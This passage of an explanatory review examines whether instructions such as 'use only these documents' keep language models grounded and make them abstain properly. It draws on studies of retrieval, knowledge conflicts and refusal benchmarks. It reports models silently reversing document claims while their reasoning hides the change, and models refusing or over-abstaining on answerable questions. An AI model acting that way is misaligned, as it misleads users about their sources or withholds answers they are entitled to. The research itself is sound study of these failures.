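# Can ordinary users reliably keep a language model to claims grounded in their documents?

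## What does it mean for an answer to stay within the documents?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, which it learns to do by training on a very large body of writing. People use these models to ask about their own documents, such as a contract, a staff handbook or a hospital letter. Many add a sentence telling the model to use only those documents and to say so if the answer is not there. That sentence contains two requests, and a model can break them in ways that are easy to mix up.

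### How a model answers from documents

The simplest way to have a model answer from a document is to put the document's text, the question and any instructions into the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model then generates its answer from all of it at once. The documents or passages that accompany the question are called the context.

When files are long or numerous, software can first find the passages relevant to a question and put only those in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models handle such passages, describes the process. Software cuts the documents into short segments, or chunks. A retriever searches these and returns as many as the developer has specified. The language model, called the generator, receives an instruction, the question and the chunks, and writes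 an answer. The retriever may miss something relevant. Consumer tools work in much the same way. Google's NotebookLM, for example, answers questions about uploaded files. According to its help page, *Learn about NotebookLM*, a notebook with many sources first retrieves the most relevant information and then builds a response from it. Someone who uploads forty files may therefore get an answer based on a handful of passages.

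Neither arrangement removes the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, the model may use its own knowledge even where that conflicts with the context, and if a prompt declares that crabs are fictional, it may revert to its training data. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave several models questions along with passages that held too little information to answer them. Leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Some of those successes were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, but Joren and colleagues attributed most of them to questions the models could already answer without any passages. These models are now two years old, but a correct answer from a newer model still wouldn't prove that the model found it in the document.

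### Grounded, true and complete

A grounded claim is a statement that the supplied documents support, whether or not it is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a test that people can apply. A statement s passes if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source. In the paper's example, the source says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates.

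So grounding leaves room for inference, and it is hard to say exactly how much. Rashkin and colleagues also discuss the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, checked against a source that lists the running times of three films. The sum is right, but the reader has to know from elsewhere that these three films make up the trilogy. A template in the Gemini guide is far stricter and forbids the model to infer anything from the facts in the context. Yet in the same guide Google advises against a blanket "do not infer", because a model may then fail at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. For most people's purposes the looser standard seems right, since someone who asks what it will cost to move in wants the sum of the deposit and the first month's rent.

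A grounded answer is not necessarily true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately judge an answer only against its source and leave the source's quality to other tests, so a grounded answer is false whenever it repeats an error in the document. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, created such cases by replacing the right name in a Wikipedia passage with a wrong one. In one passage, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer. If a model reads that passage and names Archer as the singer, its answer is grounded in the passage but false.

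Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, with a less clear-cut example. Their document gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published. The question is when Orwell wrote it, and the answer given is 1949, although he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues blame over-reliance on a correct but misleading source. By the "according to" test, however, the answer was never grounded. It goes a small step beyond the text, since a publication date does not support a claim about when the book was written.

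A statement can also be true without being supported by the document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call this a factual hallucination, using "hallucination" for any content the source does not support. For example, one of their summarising programs correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the news article it was summarising did not mention the year. Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if they led to a better summary that was still accurate. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of answers drawn from long documents, does not allow the model to bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge contradicts the document. Which rule is right depends on what the reader asked for, and a person who writes "use only these files" has asked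 for the stricter one. In 2020 strictness also had a practical justification, because Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material their programs added from outside the article was wrong. Newer models probably do much better, which would make the remaining errors harder to notice.

An answer can also be grounded and true but incomplete, and mislead by leaving out something relevant that the documents contain. *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), a test built on PDF files, includes a question about which businesses lie near a proposed development. The sample response names four and omits three more that appear in the source, and a reader without the file open would not suspect the omission. In an extreme case, a model can score well on grounding by claiming almost nothing, for instance by answering that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. Jacovi and colleagues therefore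 disqualify responses that do not properly address the request.

Smaller omissions are harder to catch. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers about research papers, subtle omissions could do as much harm as gross ones because the answer still looked informative enough. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models as checkers, scoring clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. The notes came in pairs that differed by a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the flawed note got the lower score in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the checker's design. When the error was a missing fact, it did so in 50–63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Checking whether each claim in an answer is supported therefore reveals very little about what the answer leaves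 out.

### A tenant and a lease

Suppose a tenant uploads her lease and asks a model questions about it. The lease sets the deposit at $1,500. It lets her leave on 30 days' written notice, although 60 days is usual in her area. It contains nothing about pets. She has told the model to use only the lease, and to say so if the answer is not there.

A tenant asks a model how much notice her lease requires her to give, and it answers 60 days, although the lease gives a different period. This is a knowledge conflict, in which a document disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training), and here the model used the outside fact instead of the lease. She also asks whether she can keep a cat, and the model answers that pets require the landlord's consent. Many leases contain such a clause, but hers does not, and the model has guessed about something the lease doesn't cover.

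Next she asks who can end the lease early. The model answers that either side can, on 30 days' notice. It has used the correct clause but overstated it, because the clause gives that right only to the tenant. Finally she asks how much the deposit is, and the model declines to answer, saying that the lease does not state one, although it does.

Maynez and colleagues would call the overstated clause an intrinsic hallucination, because it distorts material in the document. The 60 days and the rule about pets are extrinsic hallucinations, because they come from outside the document. The refusal over the deposit fits neither category, and an evaluation that checks only for unsupported additions could miss it.

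The notice period also shows that grounding and truth can differ. Suppose a local law overrides short notice clauses and requires 60 days. Then "60 days" correctly describes the tenant's legal position but is ungrounded, and the grounded answer, "30 days", could cost her a month's rent. If she wanted to know her legal position, her rule was the wrong one. This is a specification error, a gap between the rule a person wrote and the behaviour the person wanted. Completeness matters too, because an answer of "30 days" that omits the word "written" will not help her if she gives notice by telephone.

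### Two instructions, two tests

The tenant's sentence combines a grounding instruction, to answer only from the supplied documents, with an abstention instruction, to say so when the documents do not contain the answer. Developers treat the two as separate tools. *Reduce hallucinations*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists permission to say "I don't know" as a basic technique and restriction to the provided documents as an advanced one. Setiawan's baseline prompt contains only a grounding instruction, and the next prompt adds a rule to abstain when the context holds too little information.

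Logically, the first instruction implies the second, since a model that uses only the lease has no basis for any answer about cats. But the first instruction does not specify what the model should write instead, and a model trained to be helpful may well answer anyway. The second instruction does not imply the first. If a model is told only that it may say it doesn't know, that instruction does not prevent it from giving a notice period of 60 days based on its training.

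Grounding and abstention need different test questions. The question about the notice period tests grounding because the lease and common practice disagree. If the lease had given 60 days, we couldn't tell from a right answer where the model got it. The question about the cat tests abstention, and a model can easily pass one test and fail the other. Itai and colleagues put both instructions in their prompt and invented the companies and products in their documents so that models could not answer from training. This suits a test of abstention but is a weaker test of grounding, because the models learned little in training that could conflict with the documents.

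To score abstention, a tester needs a standard for when the documents contain an answer. Joren and colleagues call context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question, meaning that some plausible answer exists given that information. A tester can apply this standard without knowing the right answer, and the answer in the context may even be wrong. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but the context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The tenant's lease is sufficient for the question about the deposit but not the one about the cat. If an appendix gave a conflicting notice period of 45 days, the lease would also become insufficient for the question about notice.

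Setiawan's altered passages are sufficient in this sense, yet the study counts any answer to them as a failure, on the premise that a model should detect unreliable evidence. That is a reasonable goal, but neither of the tenant's instructions requires it.

With retrieval, sufficiency depends on which passages reach the model. If the retriever misses the page with the deposit, a model that reports no deposit has responded correctly to what it received, but the tenant still lacks an answer that is in her lease. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, classes such a response as faithful but incorrect. The tenant cannot tell from the reply whether the retriever or the model caused the error.

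### What "reliably" could mean

A missed abstention is an answer to a question that the documents do not support an answer to, and its rate is the share of questions with insufficient context that the model answers anyway. Over-abstention is declining to answer when the documents do support an answer, and its rate is the share of questions with sufficient context that the model declines. Suppose that the tenant and her neighbours, who have similar leases, ask 100 questions between them, with these invented results:

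| | Model answers | Model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease contains the answer | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Lease does not contain the answer | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The missed abstention rate is 6/20, or 30%, and the over-abstention rate is 8/80, or 10%. Combining the rows into one score would hide much of this difference. The model chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 86 of 100 cases, but a model that answered everything would still score 80, with a missed abstention rate of 100%. A model that declined everything would never miss an abstention, but it would be useless because it would never answer a question.

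The table records only whether the model answered, not what it wrote. Suppose that 5 of the 72 answers in the top row add an outside fact or overstate a clause. With the 6 answers in the bottom row, which are ungrounded by definition, 11 of the 78 answers, or 14%, would be ungrounded. Research on withholding doubtful answers uses two similar measures: coverage, the share of questions that a system answers (78% here), and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

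Results from real models show why one rate is not enough. Among the fifteen models that Itai and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, did best on the 60 English questions that called for abstention, getting 97% right. But it also declined 37% of the 54 questions that the passages did answer, the worst result of the fifteen. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 93% right on the first set and declined only 9% of the second, so a model can be good at abstaining without declining so many answerable questions. Comparing rates across studies needs some care, because definitions differ. Setiawan, for example, measures over-abstention only on questions that the model answers correctly when it has full support, so that it isn't penalised for declining questions it would have got wrong.

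A reliable constraint would consistently keep both ungrounded claims and over-abstention rare. How rare ungrounded claims need to be depends partly on whether individual claims or whole responses are judged. Jacovi and colleagues mark a whole response as inaccurate if a single claim in it lacks support. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being grounded, a response with 20 claims has only about an 82% chance of being fully grounded.

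Steadiness means that the rates hold when the tenant moves from the deposit to the notice period, rewords her instruction or switches to another model. Even switching languages can change them. Itai and colleagues wrote their questions in Japanese and translated them into English. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions (15%) in Japanese and 20 (37%) in English. The sample is small, but a person who had tried the model only in Japanese would have had a poor idea of how often it declined such questions in English.

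## Does telling a model to use only the documents keep its own knowledge out?

One way to test a grounding instruction is to ask a model questions it can answer unaided, give it no useful documents, and see whether it still answers. Any correct answer must come from the model's own knowledge or luck. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, ran this test on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.

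### Questions the documents do not answer

The study used 125 questions. Instead of documents, it gave the model short facts from the public database Wikidata, such as the country where a university is located. A strict prompt told the model to answer using only these facts and to list the ones it had used. A permissive prompt told it to use both the facts and its own knowledge.

Canedo scored the answers by F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. If p is the share of the words in the model's answer that are also in the correct answer, and r is the share of the words in the correct answer that are also in the model's, then F1 = 2pr/(p + r). Suppose the correct answer is "Alexander Graham Bell" and the model writes "Graham Bell". Then p is 1, r is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. An answer with no correct words scores 0, and so does a refusal.

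When given no facts, the models averaged 0.299 with a plain prompt that asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. They averaged 0.035 with the strict prompt and 0.019 with a reworded version of it. So the models could answer a fair number of these questions from their own knowledge, and the strict instruction stopped nearly all of those answers.

Canedo then paired each question with the facts from a different question. Models scored 0.005 with the strict prompt, which Canedo attributes to their declining to answer, and 0.231 with the permissive prompt. Almost all of the permissive score came from the models' own knowledge. They averaged 0.551 on questions they could already answer without facts and 0.006 on those they could not. Canedo warns against treating the gap between the two prompts as an exact measurement, because the prompts also asked for different answer formats. But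 the gap is in the same direction as in the test with no facts.

Some of this suppression might come from the unrelated text itself. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that models dropped the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases when an irrelevant passage came before the question. But in Canedo's tests, two of the six models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, did slightly better with unrelated facts than with none, although the prompts in that comparison were not identical. The near-total loss of correct answers under the strict prompt also occurred when there was no text to distract the model, so irrelevant text can't explain it.

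This is encouraging for the tenant who asks whether she can keep a cat when her lease doesn't mention pets, though her case is probably harder. Canedo's substituted facts had nothing to do with the question, whereas a lease is full of related clauses and looks as if it should include one about pets. Unrelated facts also don't contradict the model's own knowledge, so the experiment doesn't test conflicts between that knowledge and a document, like the one over her notice period.

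The strict prompt also didn't keep out all outside information when the right facts were supplied. It required models to list the facts they had used. When the supplied facts were written as plain sentences, about 10% of the facts the models listed matched nothing in the prompt. Some of these mismatches may be scoring errors, since Canedo had to correct the matching program for another format, but a model can still answer correctly and cite a fact it wasn't given.

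A smaller piece of evidence comes from *Evolve* (2026), a system in which a small model answers from stored reference sections. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the model scored 65.2–66.8% when restricted to the sections and 68.4–68.8% when it could fall back on its own knowledge. This drop of two or three points shows only that the restriction changed some answers, and the model may still have used its own knowledge for the rest. *Evolve* therefore seems to go too far in treating the drop as evidence that the restriction works, on the grounds that a model still using its own knowledge would have lost nothing.

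### What the instruction costs when the answer is there

People who add a grounding instruction usually have documents that contain the answer, so they would want to know whether the instruction makes the answers worse. Canedo tried to measure this and couldn't. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", while the permissive prompt let the model write freely, and the scoring program sometimes failed to find the answer in free text. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower in F1 than the permissive prompt when a backup method for reading free text was on, and 0.039 higher on the same responses when it was off. Both differences were statistically significant, so collecting more responses would not have helped. A fair test would need both prompts to ask for the same format, and a scorer checked on each.

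Canedo also had to retract an earlier finding. The original comparison gave models the right facts and the strict prompt in one group of trials, and no facts and no restriction in the other. Scores were lower with the facts, by 0.082 on questions that required three linked facts and by 0.338 on questions that required four. Canedo first concluded that the facts were interfering with the models' reasoning. But the prompt had also differed, so the models were free to use their own knowledge only in the trials without the facts. With the strict prompt in both groups, the facts raised scores by 0.268 on three-link questions and by 0.147 on four-link questions, although there were only 12 four-link questions and that result is inconclusive.

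In the retracted comparison, only 16 of the 43 questions that needed three or more links came with facts that included the full answer. An unrestricted model could fill the gaps, but a model under the strict prompt could not. Users who tell a model to "use only these files" will likewise lose some correct answers when the files are incomplete.

### When a document contradicts the model

Studies of knowledge conflicts have had quite different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping one name in a passage for another, much as Setiawan later did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* notes that such swaps can leave a passage incoherent, which gives the model a sign that something is wrong. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported the wrong answer throughout, and models followed them 96% of the time. Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied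 what they called context-faithful prompting and, according to Canedo's summary, showed that the phrasing of an instruction can by itself change how closely a model keeps to its context.

A large part of the disagreement therefore comes from the passages, since a model that rejects a clumsy forgery may accept a well-written one. *Three Regimes* reports that when models were given a single document and nothing to prompt their competing knowledge, four of five followed the document at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain of. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is awkward for ordinary users, because the prices, deadlines and rules they look up in their own files change often.

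Models usually follow a document in tests about names and dates, but they may not do so with more sensitive claims. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the claim. One agreed with what models generally hold to be true, for instance that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other contradicted it, saying that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Other pairs covered vaccines, mathematics, ethnic stereotypes and political questions. The model had to summarise the document in one sentence.

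A second language model then judged whether each summary reported the claim at full strength, allowing for a clearly separate disclaimer. Five people labelled a sample of 100 outputs as faithful or not, and their majority verdict matched the judge's every time. Zahraei and colleagues ran the test with a plain request, with a request to reason step by step first, and with a grounding instruction to "report ONLY what the document states" and add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. The table gives the percentage of faithful summaries for seven of the models.

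| Model | Agreeing document, plain request | Opposing document, plain request | Opposing document, grounding instruction | Opposing document, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 97.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 96.1 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 86.8 | 54.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 96.4 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
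| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 10.3 |

All seven models summarised agreeing documents almost perfectly, so they could do the task. They failed far more often with opposing documents, and the grounding instruction only partly fixed this. Across the fifteen model versions given it, the median improvement was 8.8 percentage points. Ten improved, one didn't change and four got worse.

The instruction can backfire, as it did with Gemma 3 12B. Without it, when a document contained a prejudiced claim, the model often reported the claim and then added a separate note disagreeing with it, which counted as faithful. The instruction forbade such notes, and the model stopped writing them. But it didn't switch to reporting the claim alone, and its rate of faithful answers on these documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

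The rates in the table mix silent failures with visible ones, although the subtitle of *Emergent Unfaithfulness* refers to models that "silently override" their source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score under the plain request largely because it refused. On documents with health misinformation, false science or social bias, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. On the same documents, GPT-4o refused 1.3% of the time and silently reversed the claim 14.5% of the time. One version of Tulu 3 silently reversed it 46.9% of the time. A refusal is annoying but visible, whereas a silent reversal leaves the user believing that the document says the opposite of what it does.

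The scoring also counts a summary as unfaithful if it adds a hedge such as "according to the document" to a claim that the document presents as proven. Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, such a sentence is grounded. This matters most for the study's check on real text, 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Under the plain request, seven models' summaries were scored as unfaithful for 37–46% of the posts, mainly because of hedging. Writing that a Reddit user "claims" something seems a reasonable way to report it. Only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed a post.

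Even so, the gap is too large to be an artefact of the scoring. Zahraei and colleagues also asked a direct question about each document and told the model to answer only from the document, without adding its own knowledge, much as the tenant does with her lease. On the misinformation and bias documents, 19 openly available model versions still reported opposing claims faithfully 30.6 points less often than agreeing ones. The gap was 9.5 points on mathematics and plain facts, and 0.5 on contested political, moral and scientific questions. The problem therefore seems to arise mainly where training has given a model firm knowledge or taught it to avoid a certain kind of statement. An unusual notice period in a lease is unlikely to produce so strong an effect, but a file of outdated medical advice might.

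Having the model reason first widened the gap between agreeing and opposing documents in 17 of the 22 model versions. After reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized only 10.3% of opposing documents faithfully, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. Its reasoning typically labeled the source misinformation and gave that as the reason for not reporting it. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure without mentioning that the summary would change the claim, so a user who reads the reasoning may not learn of the change.

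Training explains much of this. For the largest Tulu 3 model, the gap between agreeing and opposing documents was 4.2 points after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 31.2 after the model was further trained on which of two answers people or other models preferred. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt those preferences for a smaller model so that faithful summaries of opposing documents counted as the better answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. An instruction in a prompt has to counteract habits that training has built into the model's weights. That is one motive for training models to have less factual knowledge, as in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026).

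None of these results covers the newest models. Zahraei and colleagues tried to include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the question-answering test, but got empty or unusable outputs. Within most of the model families they tested, the larger versions had larger gaps, which suggests that scale alone won't remove the problem.

### When the documents contradict one another

A model can follow a grounding instruction and still mislead the user if the documents disagree. For example, if the tenant's lease and its appendix give different notice periods, the model could give her either one without mentioning the other.

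In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 0.8B, questions that each came with two documents supporting incompatible answers. The prompt told the model to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases, and in 22.4% it left the disagreement unresolved. In one case, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict.

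Assefa and Cho found a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted almost perfectly which document it would follow. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed which document the model used. A separate pattern, strongest before the model began its reply, was linked to whether it would disclose the conflict. When the researchers adjusted the model's activity to encourage disclosure, it acknowledged the conflict in up to 46 of 109 cases where the prompt alone had failed. Choosing a source and telling the user about the choice therefore appear to be separate processes, at least in Qwen 0.8B. That model and the only other one in the study, Gemma 3 1B, are very small by current standards, so the 35.3% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the models that most people use.

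Larger models have trouble when documents exist in several versions, as laws, contracts and staff policies often do. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,050 questions built from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Many of these documents amend or replace earlier ones, so the correct answer depends on the relevant date. Nine models answered using only what they had learned in training, using passages retrieved by software, and using the full documents behind each question.

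GPT-5.2, the best model overall, rose from 35.4% without documents to 68.5% with the full ones. Models still had trouble choosing the right version of a rule. On questions about a single document, the best result was 94.1%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieved passages. The best result was 75.3%, even with the full documents, when the model had to work out which of several rules was in force on a given date. The scoring is strict, since a wrong date alone can reduce an answer's score to zero, but someone asking about a customs duty needs the right date.

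Models did worst on 116 questions whose prompts included a passage stating a wrong version of the rule. The correct documents were also in the prompt, but no model got more than 27.6% right. A model that repeated the wrong version was following one text in the prompt over another, so this task doesn't show what Sobhani and colleagues conclude, that models tend to follow a confident answer from their own knowledge over the authoritative text. If anything, the result shows the limits of asking a model to stay within its context, since both versions were in it. Someone who uploads three versions of a staff handbook and writes "use only these files" hasn't told the model which version to follow.

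### Should a model repeat a document that it has reason to think false?

So far, departures from the document have counted as failures, but one could object that a model shouldn't repeat a document's errors when its own knowledge contradicts them. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the term "compliance" for cases where a retrieved passage determines the answer despite conflicting with the model's own knowledge, and treats them as a problem. Canedo adds a security concern. The models didn't signal that a set of facts was wrong, so someone who can alter the files behind a system may be able to change its answers without writing anything that looks like an attack. Some errors are also dangerous to repeat. For example, a parent who asks what an old leaflet recommends, and reads that babies should sleep on their stomachs, may act on it.

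The objection is a good reason not to repeat the leaflet without comment, but it doesn't justify changing what the leaflet says. Suppose a health visitor is checking a box of old leaflets to decide which to withdraw. If a model silently corrects the advice in its summary, the dangerous leaflet will look safe and stay in circulation. A lawyer looking for an unlawful clause, or the tenant checking her lease against local law, would have the same problem, because a silent correction hides the error they are trying to find.

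Silent correction also works only if the model is right. Its knowledge may be out of date, or may not include a private arrangement that makes an odd-looking clause correct. Zahraei and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it reasoned first, faithfully summarized only 42.4% of the documents that agreed with accepted knowledge, because it treated those as suspect too. The user can't catch such a mistake without rereading the document.

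Zahraei and colleagues say a model should report a document's claim when the user asks what the document claims, but may step in when the user asks what to do. This distinction is sensible, but one question can ask for both, as the parent's question about the leaflet does. A model can do both by reporting that the leaflet recommends the stomach and then saying, in a separate sentence, that this contradicts current advice. Zahraei and colleagues count such an answer as faithful in their scoring.

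A user who writes only "use nothing but the document" may be forbidding that second sentence, as happened with Gemma 3 12B. The user would probably do better to ask the model to report what the document says and to list separately anything in it that seems wrong, though Zahraei and colleagues didn't test such a prompt. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* describes a related method in which the software has the model state its own answer separately, so that a conflict with the retrieved text is visible before the model writes the final answer.

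## Does telling a model to say “not in the documents” make it abstain when it should?

Canedo's tests showed that a grounding instruction alone stops models from answering many questions that their context doesn't cover. To measure what an abstention instruction adds, Setiawan asked three models the same questions with and without it, using a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and are small enough to run on a home computer.

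### Good, missing and false evidence

GRAB-RAG has 1,000 questions. Half come from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions depend on facts in two Wikipedia passages. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

- **Supportive:** all five passages bear on the answer, with repeats where there are too few.
- **Degraded:** three of the five bear on the answer. The other two look relevant to search software but don't contain it.
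- **Missing:** all five look relevant, but none contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage has a wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four contain no answer. A clean replacement was possible for 532 questions.

The baseline prompt told the model to answer "using ONLY the provided context". Another added an instruction to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. A "reason first" prompt asked the model to work out whether the context was sufficient before deciding. Setiawan also tried two methods, described below, that compare the passages with what the model can answer from memory.

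The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets. Its last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly when given supportive passages and the abstention instruction.

| Method | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, false passage | Answered, supportive passages | Over-abstention, degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding instruction only | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
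| With abstention instruction | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reason first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Memory check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

When the evidence was missing, the abstention instruction usually made little difference, because Llama and Qwen already abstained on at least 96% of these questions with the grounding instruction alone. It made a large difference only for Phi on Natural Questions, where it reduced the share of questions answered from 26.7% to 1.0%. With the abstention instruction, no model answered more than 1% of either question set.

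However, the baseline may overstate how well a grounding instruction works. Every prompt, including the baseline, required a reply in a fixed format with a field that had to contain either "answer" or "abstain", so abstaining was always a listed option. A user who writes only "use only these files" gives no such hint, and the model may answer more often.

The abstention instruction also made models decline questions that the passages did answer. With supportive passages, the share of questions answered fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. Setiawan found that 173 (45.8%) of the 378 answers that turned into abstentions had matched the reference answer exactly. Another 134 shared at least one word with it, and some of those were probably acceptable answers in different words, so the share of lost answers that were correct is likely higher than 45.8%.

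About three quarters of this fall came from Phi. On Natural Questions, the share of questions it answered when given supportive passages dropped from 89.0% to 56.2%, while Qwen's only dropped from 92.0% to 90.8%. Phi was also the model that the instruction had helped most when the evidence was missing.

Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often the documents contain the answer. Suppose someone asks Phi 100 questions like those in Natural Questions, and the documents answer 80 of them. The instruction would prevent about 5 unsupported answers but also remove about 26 answers to questions that the documents cover. If 46% of those were correct, as in the study as a whole, the user would lose about 12 correct answers to avoid 5 unsupported ones. That could still be worthwhile for drug doses, where a wrong answer is far worse than none, but it would not be for someone searching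 old meeting notes. Qwen abstained on all the Natural Questions items with missing evidence even under the baseline prompt, so the instruction would prevent no unsupported answers and would remove about one answer.

Asking models to reason first changed little. They answered slightly fewer questions when the passage was false, but they also declined 5.3% of the questions they had answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain abstention instruction.

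### When a false passage contains an answer

The abstention instruction was much less effective when a passage contained a false answer. Models still answered 41.6% of these questions, compared with 58.2% under the baseline prompt. Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures, but the altered passages contain enough information to answer, so a model that repeats the planted answer has followed the instruction to "use only the documents".

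The results look quite different by that standard. The next table covers the 202 Natural Questions items with a false passage. All three models received each item, which gives 606 responses per prompt. The table leaves out HotpotQA because those questions depend on two passages, and the misleading version seems to have included only one of them, in altered form. A model may have abstained there because it lacked half of the evidence. Setiawan suggests instead that the replacement often broke the chain of facts, which made the false passage easier to notice.

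| Response to a false passage | Grounding instruction only | With abstention instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the planted answer | 54.3% | 43.1% |
| Gave the true answer, which was not in the passages | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Gave some other answer | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Abstained | 18.8% | 37.1% |

The first row is the right behaviour for a user who wants grounded answers. The answers in the second row are true but break the rule, because the model must have used its own knowledge or guessed. The third row is more worrying, since those answers match neither the passage nor the facts. Some may be harmless, because the scoring counts a repeat only if the response includes the whole planted name, so "Archer" instead of "Anne Archer" would be counted here. But the share is large enough that many are probably misreadings or inventions.

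Most of the abstentions would count as over-abstention by this standard, since the passage did offer an answer, but some are understandable. Setiawan checked 100 of the altered Natural Questions passages by hand and judged 10 incoherent. One altered passage from the benchmark names Samuel Adams Brewery as the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia, and a careful reader might also decline to answer from it.

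The abstention instruction also seems mostly to have made models less likely to answer at all. It removed 68 of the 329 responses that repeated the planted answer, about a fifth, and 43 of the 163 other answers, about a quarter. If the instruction had made models check their answers against the passages, ungrounded answers should have fallen much further than grounded ones.

The two remaining methods catch more false passages by using the model's memory. In the memory check, the model answers the question again without any passages. The system abstains if the model is at least 50% confident in this second answer and it differs from the answer based on the passages. The contradiction check also starts with the model's answer from memory, then uses a separate language program to test whether any passage contradicts that answer. If one does, the system abstains.

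Both methods cut the rate at which models answered questions with false passages to about 14%, but they also made models abstain on many questions they should have answered. With the memory check, models answered only a third of questions with supportive passages, and the check discarded half of the answers they would have got right. This happened because the models recalled few answers correctly. Without passages, they got only 12.0% of the questions with a planted falsehood right. When Setiawan gave the contradiction check the correct answer in place of Llama's answer from memory, over-abstention on Natural Questions with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. The check therefore works well if the user already knows the answer, but people asking questions usually don't. Setiawan presents both methods as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend them for use.

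Even if the model's memory were better, these checks would be wrong for someone who wants grounding, because they let what the model learned in training override the documents. A model that confidently recalled the usual 60 days' notice would not tell the tenant about the 30 days in her lease, because that term is unusual.

### More ways for a question to have no answer

GRAB-RAG tests only small models, and in its unanswerable questions the answer is either absent or false. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested larger models on a wider range of problems. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the passages provided, and had language models alter the question or the passages to create one of six defects:

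- The information is missing, for example when the passages describe a company's products and the question is who runs it.
- The passages contradict each other, giving revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- The question or the passages are ambiguous.
- The question assumes something false, such as that the company has a Mars division.
- The passages have the wrong level of detail, such as two salaries when the question is about the average of fifty.
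- The question asks for an opinion or a prediction.

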